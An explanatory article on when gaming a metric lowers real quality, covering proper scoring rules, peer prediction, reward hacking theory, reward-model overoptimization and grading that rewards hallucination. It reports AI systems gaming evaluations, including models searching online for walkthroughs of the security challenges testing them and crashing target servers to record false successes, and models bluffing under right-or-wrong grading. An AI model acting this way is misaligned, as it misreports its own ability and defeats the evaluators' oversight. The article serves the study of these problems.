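# When Gaming a Metric Necessarily Lowers Task Performance

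## What does it mean for gaming to cost real quality?

Evaluators who don't have time to inspect every piece of work rely on a number, called the *metric* or score. Teachers give marks, hospitals publish waiting times, and AI developers compare their systems by benchmark scores, often with one language model grading another. The metric stands in for *quality*, which is how well someone did the task. Anyone whose pay, reputation or training depends on the metric can raise it by doing better work or by *gaming*, which means raising it in any other way.

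*Costly gaming* is gaming that nobody can do without lowering the quality of their own work. *Cheap gaming* raises the metric with little or no effort or loss of score for the manipulator, whatever happens to the quality. A good deal of confusion arises because the same act can be both, ruining the work while benefiting the manipulator for little effort. Under a few scoring schemes, given stated assumptions, a manipulation that damages the work also lowers the manipulator's own score.

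Such guarantees exist for three kinds of scheme. A *proper scoring rule* pays a forecaster by comparing stated probabilities with what later happened. *Peer prediction* is for tasks where no outcome ever becomes available to check reports against, so it pays people by the statistical relation between their reports. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) distinguishes the two by whether there is an outcome to check against. Peer grading with *spot checks* has a trusted evaluator regrade a few randomly chosen reports.

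### A summariser and its pay

Suppose a summariser, human or machine, reads news articles about companies and ends each summary with "good" or "bad" to indicate whether the company should be pleased. Half the articles are good news, and the summariser's impression after reading is right nine times in ten. Game theorists call this private impression a *signal*. A *strategy* is a rule for turning the signal into a report. The rule may involve chance, so *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) defines a strategy as a map from the signal to a probability distribution over possible reports. Honesty is the strategy of reporting the signal unchanged. Other strategies include always writing "good" and writing the opposite of one's impression.

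Suppose an editor checks each verdict against the *ground truth*, a trusted record of the right answers, and awards one point for each correct verdict. A participant who reports honestly earns 0.9 points per article on average, one who always writes "good" earns 0.5, and one who writes the opposite of their honest verdict earns 0.1. Other participants' verdicts don't affect these scores, so honesty is a *dominant strategy*, meaning it is best whatever the others do. Lying lowers a participant's own score here because their average score equals their accuracy.

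Without the editor, two summarisers read each article separately, and each earns a point when their verdicts match. If both are honest, they match 82% of the time (both right in 81% of cases, both wrong in 1%). If only one switches to always writing "good", the match rate falls to 50%, and if only one reverses every verdict, it falls to 18%. Neither can gain by departing from honesty alone, so honesty is an *equilibrium*. Both always writing "good" is also an equilibrium, and it earns each summariser a full point per article, more than honesty does, but readers learn nothing from the verdicts.

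A scheme is *incentive compatible* when honest reporting is a best strategy under stated assumptions. Of the two pay plans, the one with an editor makes honesty best whatever the other summariser does, while matching makes it best only if the other summariser is honest too. Kong and Schoenebeck found a way to get the stronger guarantee without an editor, provided that participants answer many similar questions. Their scheme pays for the information that two people's reports share, not for agreement alone. Two summarisers who always write "good" agree perfectly, but their reports share no information, so they earn nothing.

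### Harm with a reward and harm with a penalty

"Gaming the metric harms the work" can mean either that raising the score on a flawed metric makes the work worse, or that a manipulation lowers both the score and the quality of the work.

In automatic summarisation, training on a metric has raised the score while making the summaries worse. ROUGE, a standard metric, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) compares a model that learned by imitating human summaries with one that learned by reinforcement, with a ROUGE score as its reward. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the model trained on ROUGE scored 41.16 on single-word overlap, against 38.30 for the model trained by imitation. Five people then rated each summary for 100 of the articles on a scale from 1 to 10.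 They rated the ROUGE-trained model lower on both readability (4.18 against 6.76) and relevance (6.32 against 7.14). One of its summaries, of a Formula One report, scored 50.00 although it contained fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race."

Raising the ROUGE score did not always lower quality. A third version, trained on a blend of imitation and ROUGE, beat the version trained only on imitation on both ROUGE (39.87) and the two human ratings (7.04 and 7.45). The theory of reward hacking, the study of systems that exploit flaws in the objective their designers gave them, deals with when an ordinary metric becomes harmful.

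*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) reports an experiment in which score and quality fell together. Robertson and Koyejo asked a language model whether two summaries came from the same source, rather than which was better, and scored each summariser by how reliably the model could tell matched pairs from mismatched ones. This score, called TVD-MI, is 0 when the model does no better than chance and 1 when it never errs. Faithful summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles scored 0.702, while summaries from a program instructed to manipulate the facts scored 0.371.

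Only the second pattern deters anyone from gaming the metric. In the ROUGE experiment, the damage fell on readers, and each step towards broken sentences could still earn a higher reward, so the reward did not discourage them. Proof that optimising a metric ruins the work is a reason to distrust the metric, but it doesn't give the manipulator a reason to stop.

### Four cases

Some attempts to raise a score also improve the work. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes improvement, which changes both the score and the true outcome, from gaming, which changes only the score. If we exclude improvement and also count manipulations that make the work worse as gaming, four cases matter.

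Several of the examples come from *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which altered reviews, summaries and answers in set ways and recorded how the scores changed. Four of its metrics were *LLM judges*, language models that rate a text's quality directly.

| Score | Quality | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Down | Training on ROUGE raised word overlap and made summaries less readable, in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* |
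| Up | Unchanged | Rewording news summaries without changing their meaning raised the scores from three of the four LLM judges that Xu and colleagues tested |
| Down | Down | Manipulating the facts cut TVD-MI from 0.702 to 0.371, in the experiment by Robertson and Koyejo |
| Unchanged | Down | Swapping every "good" for "bad" and the reverse misleads readers but preserves the shared information, as Kong and Schoenebeck point out |

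Filler is a stronger example than rewording, since one could argue that a better-worded summary is a better summary. Xu and colleagues also appended the same empty sentences to every text, and GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, scored the padded texts higher on all three of their peer-review collections.

*Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) gives a short proof that, in safety audits of online platforms, any metric that scores wording directly can be gamed if two versions of a post mean the same thing but get different harm scores from the detector. The platform can show users only the lower-scoring version. This improves the audit result, but users still see the same harmful content.

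Which row a manipulation falls into depends on the metric as much as on the manipulation. Xu and colleagues replaced news summaries with new ones written from only the headline and the opening paragraph. Claude Sonnet 4.5, as a judge, scored the replacements higher, by 0.28 standard deviations. TVD-MI did not move significantly. A third metric, GEM, which measures how much easier a reference text becomes to predict once a language model has read the summary, went down. So one piece of corner-cutting earned a reward, went unnoticed or drew a penalty, according to who was scoring. (How much quality fell is open to some argument, since Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote fluent replacements and the opening of a news story holds much of its content.)

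The last row of the table is easy to overlook because many formal results show only that gaming cannot *raise* the score. Robertson calls a scheme "weakly robust" if garbling a report (passing it through some further random distortion) cannot increase the best score that the evaluator's choice of comparison could yield. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025), which covers settings where many parties train a shared model without pooling their data, has a condition of similar strength, that no participant can improve the metric without also improving the common welfare. Conditions like these rule out both rows in which the score rises. They still allow worse work at the same score, and a summariser who would rather not read the whole article gains by getting the same score for less effort. To deter laziness, gaming must strictly lower the score, and the loss must matter more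 to the summariser than the effort saved.

Sometimes a strict fall cannot be guaranteed. Kong and Schoenebeck proved that, in certain settings, no truthful scheme can reward honest reporting strictly more than consistent relabelling unless the designer knows beforehand how the signals are distributed. An evaluator who has only the reports, and doesn't know how often "good" should appear, can't distinguish honest summarisers from summarisers who have all swapped "good" and "bad".

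### The three parts of a guarantee

Every guarantee that gaming a metric lowers real quality holds only for certain manipulations, and it assumes something about what the manipulator wants and how the metric relates to quality. Later sections examine each scheme on these three points.

The guarantee behind TVD-MI rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem that altering one report, using only that report and independent randomness, cannot increase the information it shares with another. Robertson and Koyejo therefore limit their claim to participants who distort their own signal and do not coordinate their randomness. They name one attack outside this limit, which they did not test: a summariser could include as much detail from the source as possible, useful or not, to increase the overlap with other summaries. An AI agent with tools has other options that the theorem does not cover,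 such as looking up the answer. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported in 2025 that models had searched the internet for walkthroughs of the security challenges meant to test them. On another benchmark, models crashed the target server without exploiting the intended vulnerability, and at least 4.8% of the logs showed a success achieved by this kind of cheating.

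The usual assumption is that a participant cares only about the expected score. In the earlier example of the summariser and the editor, writing "good" after reading an article that looks like bad news cuts the summariser's chance of a point from 0.9 to 0.1, an expected loss of 0.8 points. If the company in the article offers a bribe worth more than that to the summariser, the summariser does better by lying, even though the scoring scheme has not changed.

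The cost of each action matters just as much. Miller and colleagues work through a case in which an applicant's skill Y depends on a trait X, and the evaluator scores only Z, a by-product of the skill. The applicant can change X and can also fake Z by changing it directly. The cost of these changes is quadratic, with a cross-term C₁₂ that is negative when making one change lowers the cost of the other and positive when it raises it. If the score rises one for one with Z, the applicant's best response changes true skill by −C₁₂. When C₁₂ is negative, the applicant therefore improves, even though only the by-product is scored. The same scoring rule makes the applicant less skilled if C₁₂ is positive, so the metric alone isn't enough to predict which will happen.

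The link to quality can fail in two places. One is the step from the theoretical quantity to the number a computer actually produces. Xu and colleagues show that if the estimate stays within ε of the true shared information for every manipulated text, no manipulation can raise the expected score by more than 2ε. They call this condition strong, since a manipulated text may be unlike anything the estimating model has handled before.

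The other link, between the theoretical quantity and good work, can weaken as the work changes. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), ROUGE agreed with human labellers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from a baseline model, but only about 50%, or chance, for summaries from a model trained on human preferences. Shared information is also an imperfect guide to quality, and Robertson and Koyejo present TVD-MI mainly as a signal of how much information a text preserves, to use alongside other judgement. In their results, human-written reference summaries scored 0.636, below the 0.702 for faithful machine summaries and barely above the 0.623 for summaries that a program had filled with invented conspiracy theories. The LLM judge did far worse without the source article, giving the conspiracy theories 0.777 and the human references 0.117. Still, a summariser that switched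 from faithful summaries to fabrication would have lost only about a ninth of its TVD-MI score, so even a modest outside reward for fabricating could offset the loss.

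## When does pushing up an ordinary metric lower the true objective?

For most metrics, including exam marks, word overlap and learned models of human preference, there is no proof that gaming them will lower quality. Raising such a metric sometimes lowers quality and sometimes doesn't, as with ROUGE. Much of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and shifts towards those that earn a numerical reward. Researchers in that field call the metric the *proxy reward* and the quality it stands for the *true reward*.

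### Hackable pairs of rewards

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards *hackable* over a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J is a policy's expected total reward. A tie on either side does not count.

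One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the metric counts only the attic, the metric and the true objective are a hackable pair, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer those two clean. If the metric counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because with only one room left out, no set of rooms can score lower than another on the metric and be better for the owner.

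This safety depends on the robot either cleaning a room or leaving it. Suppose it can also randomise, and it cleans the attic half the time and never cleans another room. It then averages half a point on both the metric and quality. Cleaning only the kitchen earns zero on the metric but a full point of quality. Switching from that to the random policy raises the metric and lowers quality, so the pair is now hackable.

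Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens very generally, in any environment with finitely many states and actions. Suppose the set of policies contains an open set, roughly some policy together with every slight variation of it. Then any unhackable pair of rewards is either *trivial* (one of the rewards gives every policy the same value) or *equivalent* (both rank all the policies identically).

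The reason is that expected reward is linear. A policy's expected reward is the sum, over all combinations of situation and action, of each combination's reward times its *visit count*, which is how often the policy is expected to produce it, with later visits discounted. Each reward therefore has one direction of steepest increase, which is the same everywhere in the space of visit counts. If two rewards have different directions, some small step raises one and lowers the other. For example, if the metric is x and the true objective is x + y, adding 1 to x and subtracting 2 from y raises the metric by 1 and lowers the objective by 1. In an open set, a small enough step in any direction stays inside the set, so the set contains two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders. The only exceptions are rewards that share a direction, which makes them equivalent, and constant rewards, which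 have no direction.

The theorem about open sets still applies if we consider only policies that already score close to the maximum, since that set also contains an open set. Skalse and colleagues showed that finite sets of policies, by contrast, always allow a non-trivial, non-equivalent unhackable pair, although *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The 2026 paper also derives the theorem from a more general argument that does not need linearity. That argument also covers systems that plan with an inaccurate model of their environment, even when the reward is perfect.

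Calling a metric hackable is a much weaker claim than saying that optimising it will cause harm. It means that the metric ranks some pair of policies wrongly, but an optimiser may never move from the better policy to the worse one. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts policies with high quality and a low score. An optimiser is unlikely to find these, and missing them does no damage. A robot that starts in a dirty house and learns to maximise the attic-and-bedroom metric ends with at least two clean rooms, whether or not the metric is hackable. Skalse and colleagues also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built flawed rewards for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five.

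### When measured and unmeasured work compete

The robot does no harm because cleaning the attic takes nothing away from the kitchen. If its battery were limited, cleaning the attic might leave too little charge for the kitchen. Economists have studied this problem in employment. The classic treatment is *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), and a simplified version of its model needs only two tasks.

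Suppose a teacher spends D hours on exam drill, which the school measures, and R hours on teaching pupils to reason, which it does not. An hour of reasoning is worth three times as much to the pupils as an hour of drill, so quality is D + 3R. The teacher gets 3 units of satisfaction from every hour of either kind, and a bonus b for each hour of drill. Against this stands the cost of effort, ½D² + ½R² + cDR. As in the skill example of Miller and colleagues, the cross-term c is positive when each task makes the other more tiring (the tasks are *substitutes*) and negative when each makes the other easier (they are *complements*). The teacher does best by working until the next hour of each kind costs as much as it brings in:

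D + cR = 3 + b and R + cD = 3.

| Bonus b | Substitutes (c = 0.5) | Independent (c = 0) | Complements (c = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | D = 2, R = 2, quality 8 | D = 3, R = 3, quality 12 | D = 6, R = 6, quality 24 |
| 1.5 | D = 4, R = 1, quality 7 | D = 4.5, R = 3, quality 13.5 | D = 8, R = 7, quality 29 |
| 3 | D = 6, R = 0, quality 6 | D = 6, R = 3, quality 15 | D = 10, R = 8, quality 34 |

When the two kinds of work are substitutes, the bonus triples the measured work and cuts quality by a quarter. The same bonus increases both kinds of work and does no harm if they are complements.

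Even when the tasks compete, a bonus lowers quality only if what the metric omits is valuable enough for its loss to outweigh the gain. If an hour of reasoning is worth v hours of drill, each unit of bonus changes quality by (1 − vc)/(1 − c²), which is negative only when vc is greater than 1. If reasoning were worth the same as drill, quality in the substitutes column would rise from 4 to 5 to 6, even as reasoning disappeared from the classroom. When the loss does outweigh the gain, the best bonus may be zero, and Holmstrom and Milgrom use their model to explain why employers pay fixed wages even where good, objective measures of output exist.

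Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a stronger result for a machine that keeps optimising. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, all of which draw on limited resources, and the machine's metric omits at least one of them. The result assumes that going far enough in any direction is either impossible or terrible by the person's own standards. If the omitted attribute can fall far enough and the machine pushes the metric to its limit, the person's utility eventually drops below any given level, whatever optimisation method the machine uses. The model excludes complements, since more of any attribute always uses up resources. The result also does not hold if the machine must leave the unmeasured attributes unchanged, because every gain in a suitable metric then raises the person's utility.

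### Why quality often rises before it falls

Optimizing an incomplete metric can raise the true objective considerably before lowering it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a content platform that values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, but measures only revenue and engagement quality. The squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100, so each extra unit of an attribute uses up more of that limit than the last. If the platform starts with 1 on each measured attribute and 7 on each unmeasured one, the total is 16. Shifting resources towards the measured pair raises the metric throughout, but the total rises only until all four attributes reach 5, where it peaks at 20. By the time the unmeasured pair reaches zero, each measured attribute is about 7.07 and the total has fallen to about 14.1, lower than at the start.

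The standard measurements of this pattern in language models come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used models of the GPT-3 generation. Collecting enough quality ratings from people would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human raters. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and tracked how the large one scored its outputs.

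They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was *best-of-n*, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. They measured how far the model's outputs had moved from their original distribution by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and wrote d for its square root. The true reward R, starting from zero, followed these curves:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
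- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β the effect that eventually reverses it. Under best-of-n, true reward peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

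Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, a reward model trained only on cases where longer answers are better will keep rewarding length after the extra words stop helping. Well-behaved noise in the metric can't produce the fall. If the metric equals quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with equal variance, then each extra point of metric comes with half a point of quality on average. More noise shrinks this gain but never makes it negative.

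*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem about methods that select among a model's outputs. The theorem assumes that quality is bounded and that stronger selection smoothly shifts probability towards outputs with higher scores, with the largest relative increase for the highest-scoring outputs. Best-of-n meets the second condition. Under these assumptions, as selection gets stronger, average quality either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. It can therefore rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout.

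As stated, the theorem is too broad. Let u be an output's percentile on the metric, from 0 to 1, and suppose its quality is u − 0.5u¹⁰ + 0.1u¹⁰⁰⁰. This function is bounded and meets the stated conditions, so the theorem's classification predicts steady improvement. But average quality under best-of-n rises from 0.455 at n = 1 to 0.670 at n = 6, falls to 0.536 at n = 200, and rises again to 0.591 at n = 10,000. The proof fails because it applies a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with n.

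For best-of-n, the conclusion does hold if quality, plotted against the metric's percentile, has at most one turning point. If that turning point is a peak below the top of the metric's range, raising n must eventually lower quality, because the winner at large n nearly always comes from the highest percentiles. The range where the metric is wrong can be small. In one of Khalaf and colleagues' experiments, it covered only the top 5% of 60,000 responses, yet from around n = 50, a well-tuned softer form of selection gave about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n.

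### Training, selection and prompts compared

A developer can raise a model's score by training its weights, selecting among its outputs or rewriting its prompt. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares these three methods without a language model, using a toy setting with five possible outputs, which is small enough to calculate everything exactly.

| Output | a | b | c | d | e |
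|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 50% | 30% | 16% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Quality | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Metric A | 0 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Metric B | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Metric A overrates two rare outputs, while metric B overrates the most common one. As a stand-in for training, Wahi reweights the five outputs freely, with increasing pressure towards high scores. Selection is best-of-n with up to 4,096 samples. The stand-in for prompting can tilt the probabilities only along one fixed pattern and by a limited amount.

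Average quality starts at 0.309. Under metric A, training raises it to 0.666 before it drops to 0.398, and selection raises it to 0.680 before it falls towards 0.100, the quality of output e. Prompting ends at 0.603 because it can't concentrate entirely on e. Under metric B, training and selection lower quality from the outset. Prompting ends at 0.042, so its limit doesn't protect quality when the badly scored output is already common.

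How far a method moves the model is therefore a poor guide to how much damage it can do. Wahi gives another example, comparing two sets of policies. The set that stays much closer to the starting point (a KL divergence of at most 0.013, against 0.280) allows more exploitation of the metric. Exploitation can also leave quality unchanged. In a production system Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the vocabulary the judge favoured, while the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same.

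### Errors that are harmless or even helpful

Some errors in a metric speed up real improvement. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies reward errors as harmful, benign or beneficial under policy gradient, the usual family of methods for training language models by reinforcement learning. The theory covers a simplified model with a single prompt and exact gradients.

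In the simplest version, the tendency to produce an output grows at a rate equal to its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose a model gives a bad answer (reward 0) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (reward 0.5) 50% of the time and an excellent one (reward 1) 1% of the time. The average reward is 0.26. The mediocre answer's growth rate is 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12 and the excellent answer's is 0.01 × 0.74 = 0.0074, so the tendency to give the mediocre answer initially grows about sixteen times as fast. Shang and colleagues prove that a model can remain stuck near such answers for an arbitrarily long time. If the metric wrongly gives the mediocre answer zero, the average falls to 0.01 and only the excellent answer's tendency grows.

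Errors are usually benign if the wrong score is below the model's initial average score, because training moves the model away from such outputs anyway. The exception is an error that undervalues the best output. Errors are also benign if they affect only outputs that the model hardly ever produces, but this guarantee is for a fixed length of training, and the permitted probability of the wrongly scored outputs shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. The guarantee therefore doesn't contradict Wahi's example, where an output with a starting probability of 0.5% ruined the outcome. The theory also doesn't cover best-of-n, which will almost certainly find such an output in 4,096 draws.

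The same group also tested reward models in practice. Accuracy measures that weighted errors by their likely harm usually predicted a trained language model's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was still sometimes weak.

### Which conditions make harm necessary?

Harm is unavoidable only when something forces the optimiser into the region where quality falls as the metric rises. For the teacher, this requires tasks that compete for effort and unmeasured work valuable enough that vc exceeds 1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, it requires scarce resources, an omitted attribute that can fall a long way, and endless optimisation. Under best-of-n, it is enough that quality has a single peak below the metric's top percentile and that n keeps growing. If resources are not scarce, or optimisation stops early enough, the harm may never occur.

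Hackability on its own makes harm possible and no more, as does an imperfect correlation between metric and quality. For correlated metrics there is even a partial guarantee in the other direction. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from an existing reference policy under which metric and quality have correlation r. If a new policy takes only actions that the reference policy sometimes takes, and raises the metric by m standard deviations, then quality changes by at least

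r·m − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − m²)

standard deviations, where χ² measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the old. With r = 0.8, m = 1 and χ² = 2, quality must rise by at least 0.2. If the same gain in the metric takes a larger change in behaviour, with χ² = 5, the bound drops to −0.4, and quality could go either way.

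## How does a proper scoring rule make a dishonest forecast costly?

A weather forecaster's chance of rain and a language model's stated confidence in its answer are both probabilities that an evaluator can check once the outcome or the right answer is known. Some metrics for scoring such probabilities guarantee that any dishonest report lowers the forecaster's expected score.

Let q be the reported probability, and let a be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A scoring rule turns q and a into a score. The rule is *proper* if a forecaster who believes the event has probability p can't improve their expected score by reporting anything other than p. It is *strictly proper* if reporting anything else makes their expected score worse. The two best-known strictly proper rules are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. The Brier score is a loss, (q − a)², so lower is better. The logarithmic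 score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is 0 for a forecaster who was certain and right, and it falls without limit as that probability approaches zero.

Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has a probability of 0.7. An honest report has an expected Brier loss of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting 0.9, perhaps to sound more decisive, raises the expected loss to 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. In general, the expected loss is

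p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term comes from the forecaster's uncertainty about the event, and no report can reduce it. The second is the penalty for dishonesty, here 0.2² = 0.04.

A linear loss, |q − a|, rewards exaggeration, even though it also penalizes forecasts more the further they are from the truth.

| Report (belief is 0.7) | Expected Brier loss | Expected linear loss | Expected log score |
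|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 | −0.76 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −∞ |

Under the linear loss, anyone who thinks rain is more likely than not does best by claiming to be certain of it.

These calculations assume that the forecaster cares only about the expected score and cannot influence the event. They therefore don't apply to contests or self-fulfilling forecasts, which the next section covers.

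### Curves and tangent lines

Let G(p) be the expected score of a forecaster who believes an event has probability p and reports it honestly. G is convex for every proper scoring rule. For example, if we negate the Brier loss to make it a reward, G(p) = −p(1 − p), a valley-shaped curve with its lowest point at p = 0.5.

Each report fixes two scores, one for each outcome. A report of 0.9 gets −0.01 if it rains and −0.81 if it doesn't, so a forecaster who makes that report while believing p expects a score of −0.81 + 0.8p, which is a straight line in p. The line touches the curve at p = 0.9, where the report is honest. At p = 0.7 the line is at −0.25 and the curve is at −0.21, so the gap is the same 0.04 as before.

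A convex curve, one that never bends downwards, lies on or above all its tangent lines. If a scoring rule takes its scores from the tangents to such a curve, no dishonest forecast can have a higher expected score than an honest one, so any convex curve defines a proper rule. Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that, for finitely many outcomes, every proper rule has this form. Gneiting and Raftery extended the result to more general outcomes in 2007, and Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea back to McCarthy in 1956. For the log score, the curve is minus the entropy of the forecast, which is why the log score can also be used to estimate information. The linear loss is not proper because its score lines cut through its curve.

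If part of the curve is straight, all the reports along that part share one line, and a forecaster can lie within it without lowering their expected score. Such a rule is proper but not strictly proper. As with the "weakly robust" schemes discussed earlier, gaming cannot raise the expected score but does not always lower it.

### Honest ignorance

A proper rule rewards a forecaster for reporting a belief honestly, even if the forecaster did no work to form it. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, give the example of an analyst who forecasts whether a project will succeed. Without research, the analyst puts the probability of success at 0.5. Research is equally likely to move it to 0.75 or 0.25.

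A quadratic rule that pays 100 × [1 − (q − a)²], a form of the Brier score, gives the analyst an expected payment of 75 without research and 81.25 with it. If the research costs 10, an analyst who cares only about average pay will skip it and honestly report 0.5. A threshold rule could instead pay 100 if the report is on the correct side of 0.5 and nothing otherwise. Research would then raise expected pay from 50 to 75, a gain of 25 for the same maximum payment.

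The threshold rule is also proper, but its curve is a V with two straight arms, so an analyst who believes 0.75 expects to earn the same by reporting 0.6 or 0.9 as by reporting 0.75. The rule gives the analyst four times the incentive to do research, but no incentive to report the result precisely. According to Liu and Saona's review of the field, V-shaped rules are the best way to motivate a single piece of research when payments are capped, the analyst is indifferent to risk and the designer knows what the research could reveal.

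Other rules work better under other conditions. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) finds that the quadratic rule gives the best worst-case incentive across a large family of settings. The same paper finds that when forecasters must study several quantities at once, paying the average of separate scores is far from optimal, and it is better to score only the quantity on which the forecaster expects to do best. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (2023) finds that if the forecaster can decide repeatedly whether to keep investigating, the rule that gets the most effort need not be a simple reward for guessing correctly.

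The quadratic rule gives at least some reward for knowledge, which a measure of *calibration* alone does not. A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they state. Someone who knows that half of all projects succeed can be perfectly calibrated by reporting 50% for each one, without learning anything about any particular project. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, therefore report calibration error but rely on proper scores to choose between methods.

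### Right-or-wrong grading pays for guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or "I don't know", and they do not ask for a probability. A model with a 10% chance of being right expects 0.1 points from a guess and 0 from saying "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a major reason why models still state falsehoods with confidence. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". A model can game such grading by bluffing, because a wrong guess never lowers its score, even though the errors harm readers.

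Their remedy is to tell the model a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error. An answer with probability p of being correct then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points, and a guess with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.6 points on average. The model's best expected score is flat at zero up to p = t and then rises in a straight line. This is another convex curve with a single kink, so the scheme is a proper rule for a very coarse report: "above t" or "below t". It gives no reason to distinguish 76% confidence from 99%.

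Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how grading affects a developer's incentives. They gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The safeguard reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, which fell from 0.49 to 0.36 for Grok 4. A developer judged by accuracy would therefore drop it. With one point deducted per error, the safeguard raised all four scores, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.21.

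Models may still respond poorly to a penalty. When the instructions stated penalties of 3 or 9 points, the models abstained more often, but without the safeguard all four still had negative scores, which is worse than if they had never answered.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers often train models to reason with the same right-or-wrong score as a reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, replaced it with a method they call RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes out its reasoning, an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

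c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. The first term rewards correctness and the second subtracts the Brier loss.

In this setting, the model can influence the event it is forecasting, which breaks one of the assumptions behind the earlier calculations. It can deliberately give a wrong answer, report zero confidence and incur no Brier loss. Damani and colleagues therefore had to prove both that the best confidence to report for any given answer is its true probability of being correct, and that among answers with honestly stated confidence, the one most likely to be correct gets the highest reward.

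Both follow from a short calculation. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the first term is worth p on average, and the expected Brier loss is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The expected reward is therefore

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

The model's expected score is highest when q = p, where it equals p². Since p² rises with p, a better answer always has a higher expected score. An honest answer with an even chance of being right scores 0.25 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence scores 0.

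RLCR changes how much the expected reward rises as a model improves. Raising the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.03 to the expected reward, and raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. Under right-or-wrong grading, either improvement adds 0.1, so early progress on hard questions earns less reward under RLCR.

The second guarantee does not hold for every proper rule. If we replace the Brier loss with the log score, an honestly stated confidence of p earns

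p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

on average. At p = 0.5 this is 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19, so the deliberately wrong answer, which still earns 0, is now the better choice. An honest attempt pays off only if its chance of success is above about 65%. The trouble comes from low confidence. A model that states 1% confidence and turns out to be right gains 1 point for correctness but loses 4.6 for its poor forecast, so it would rather be wrong.

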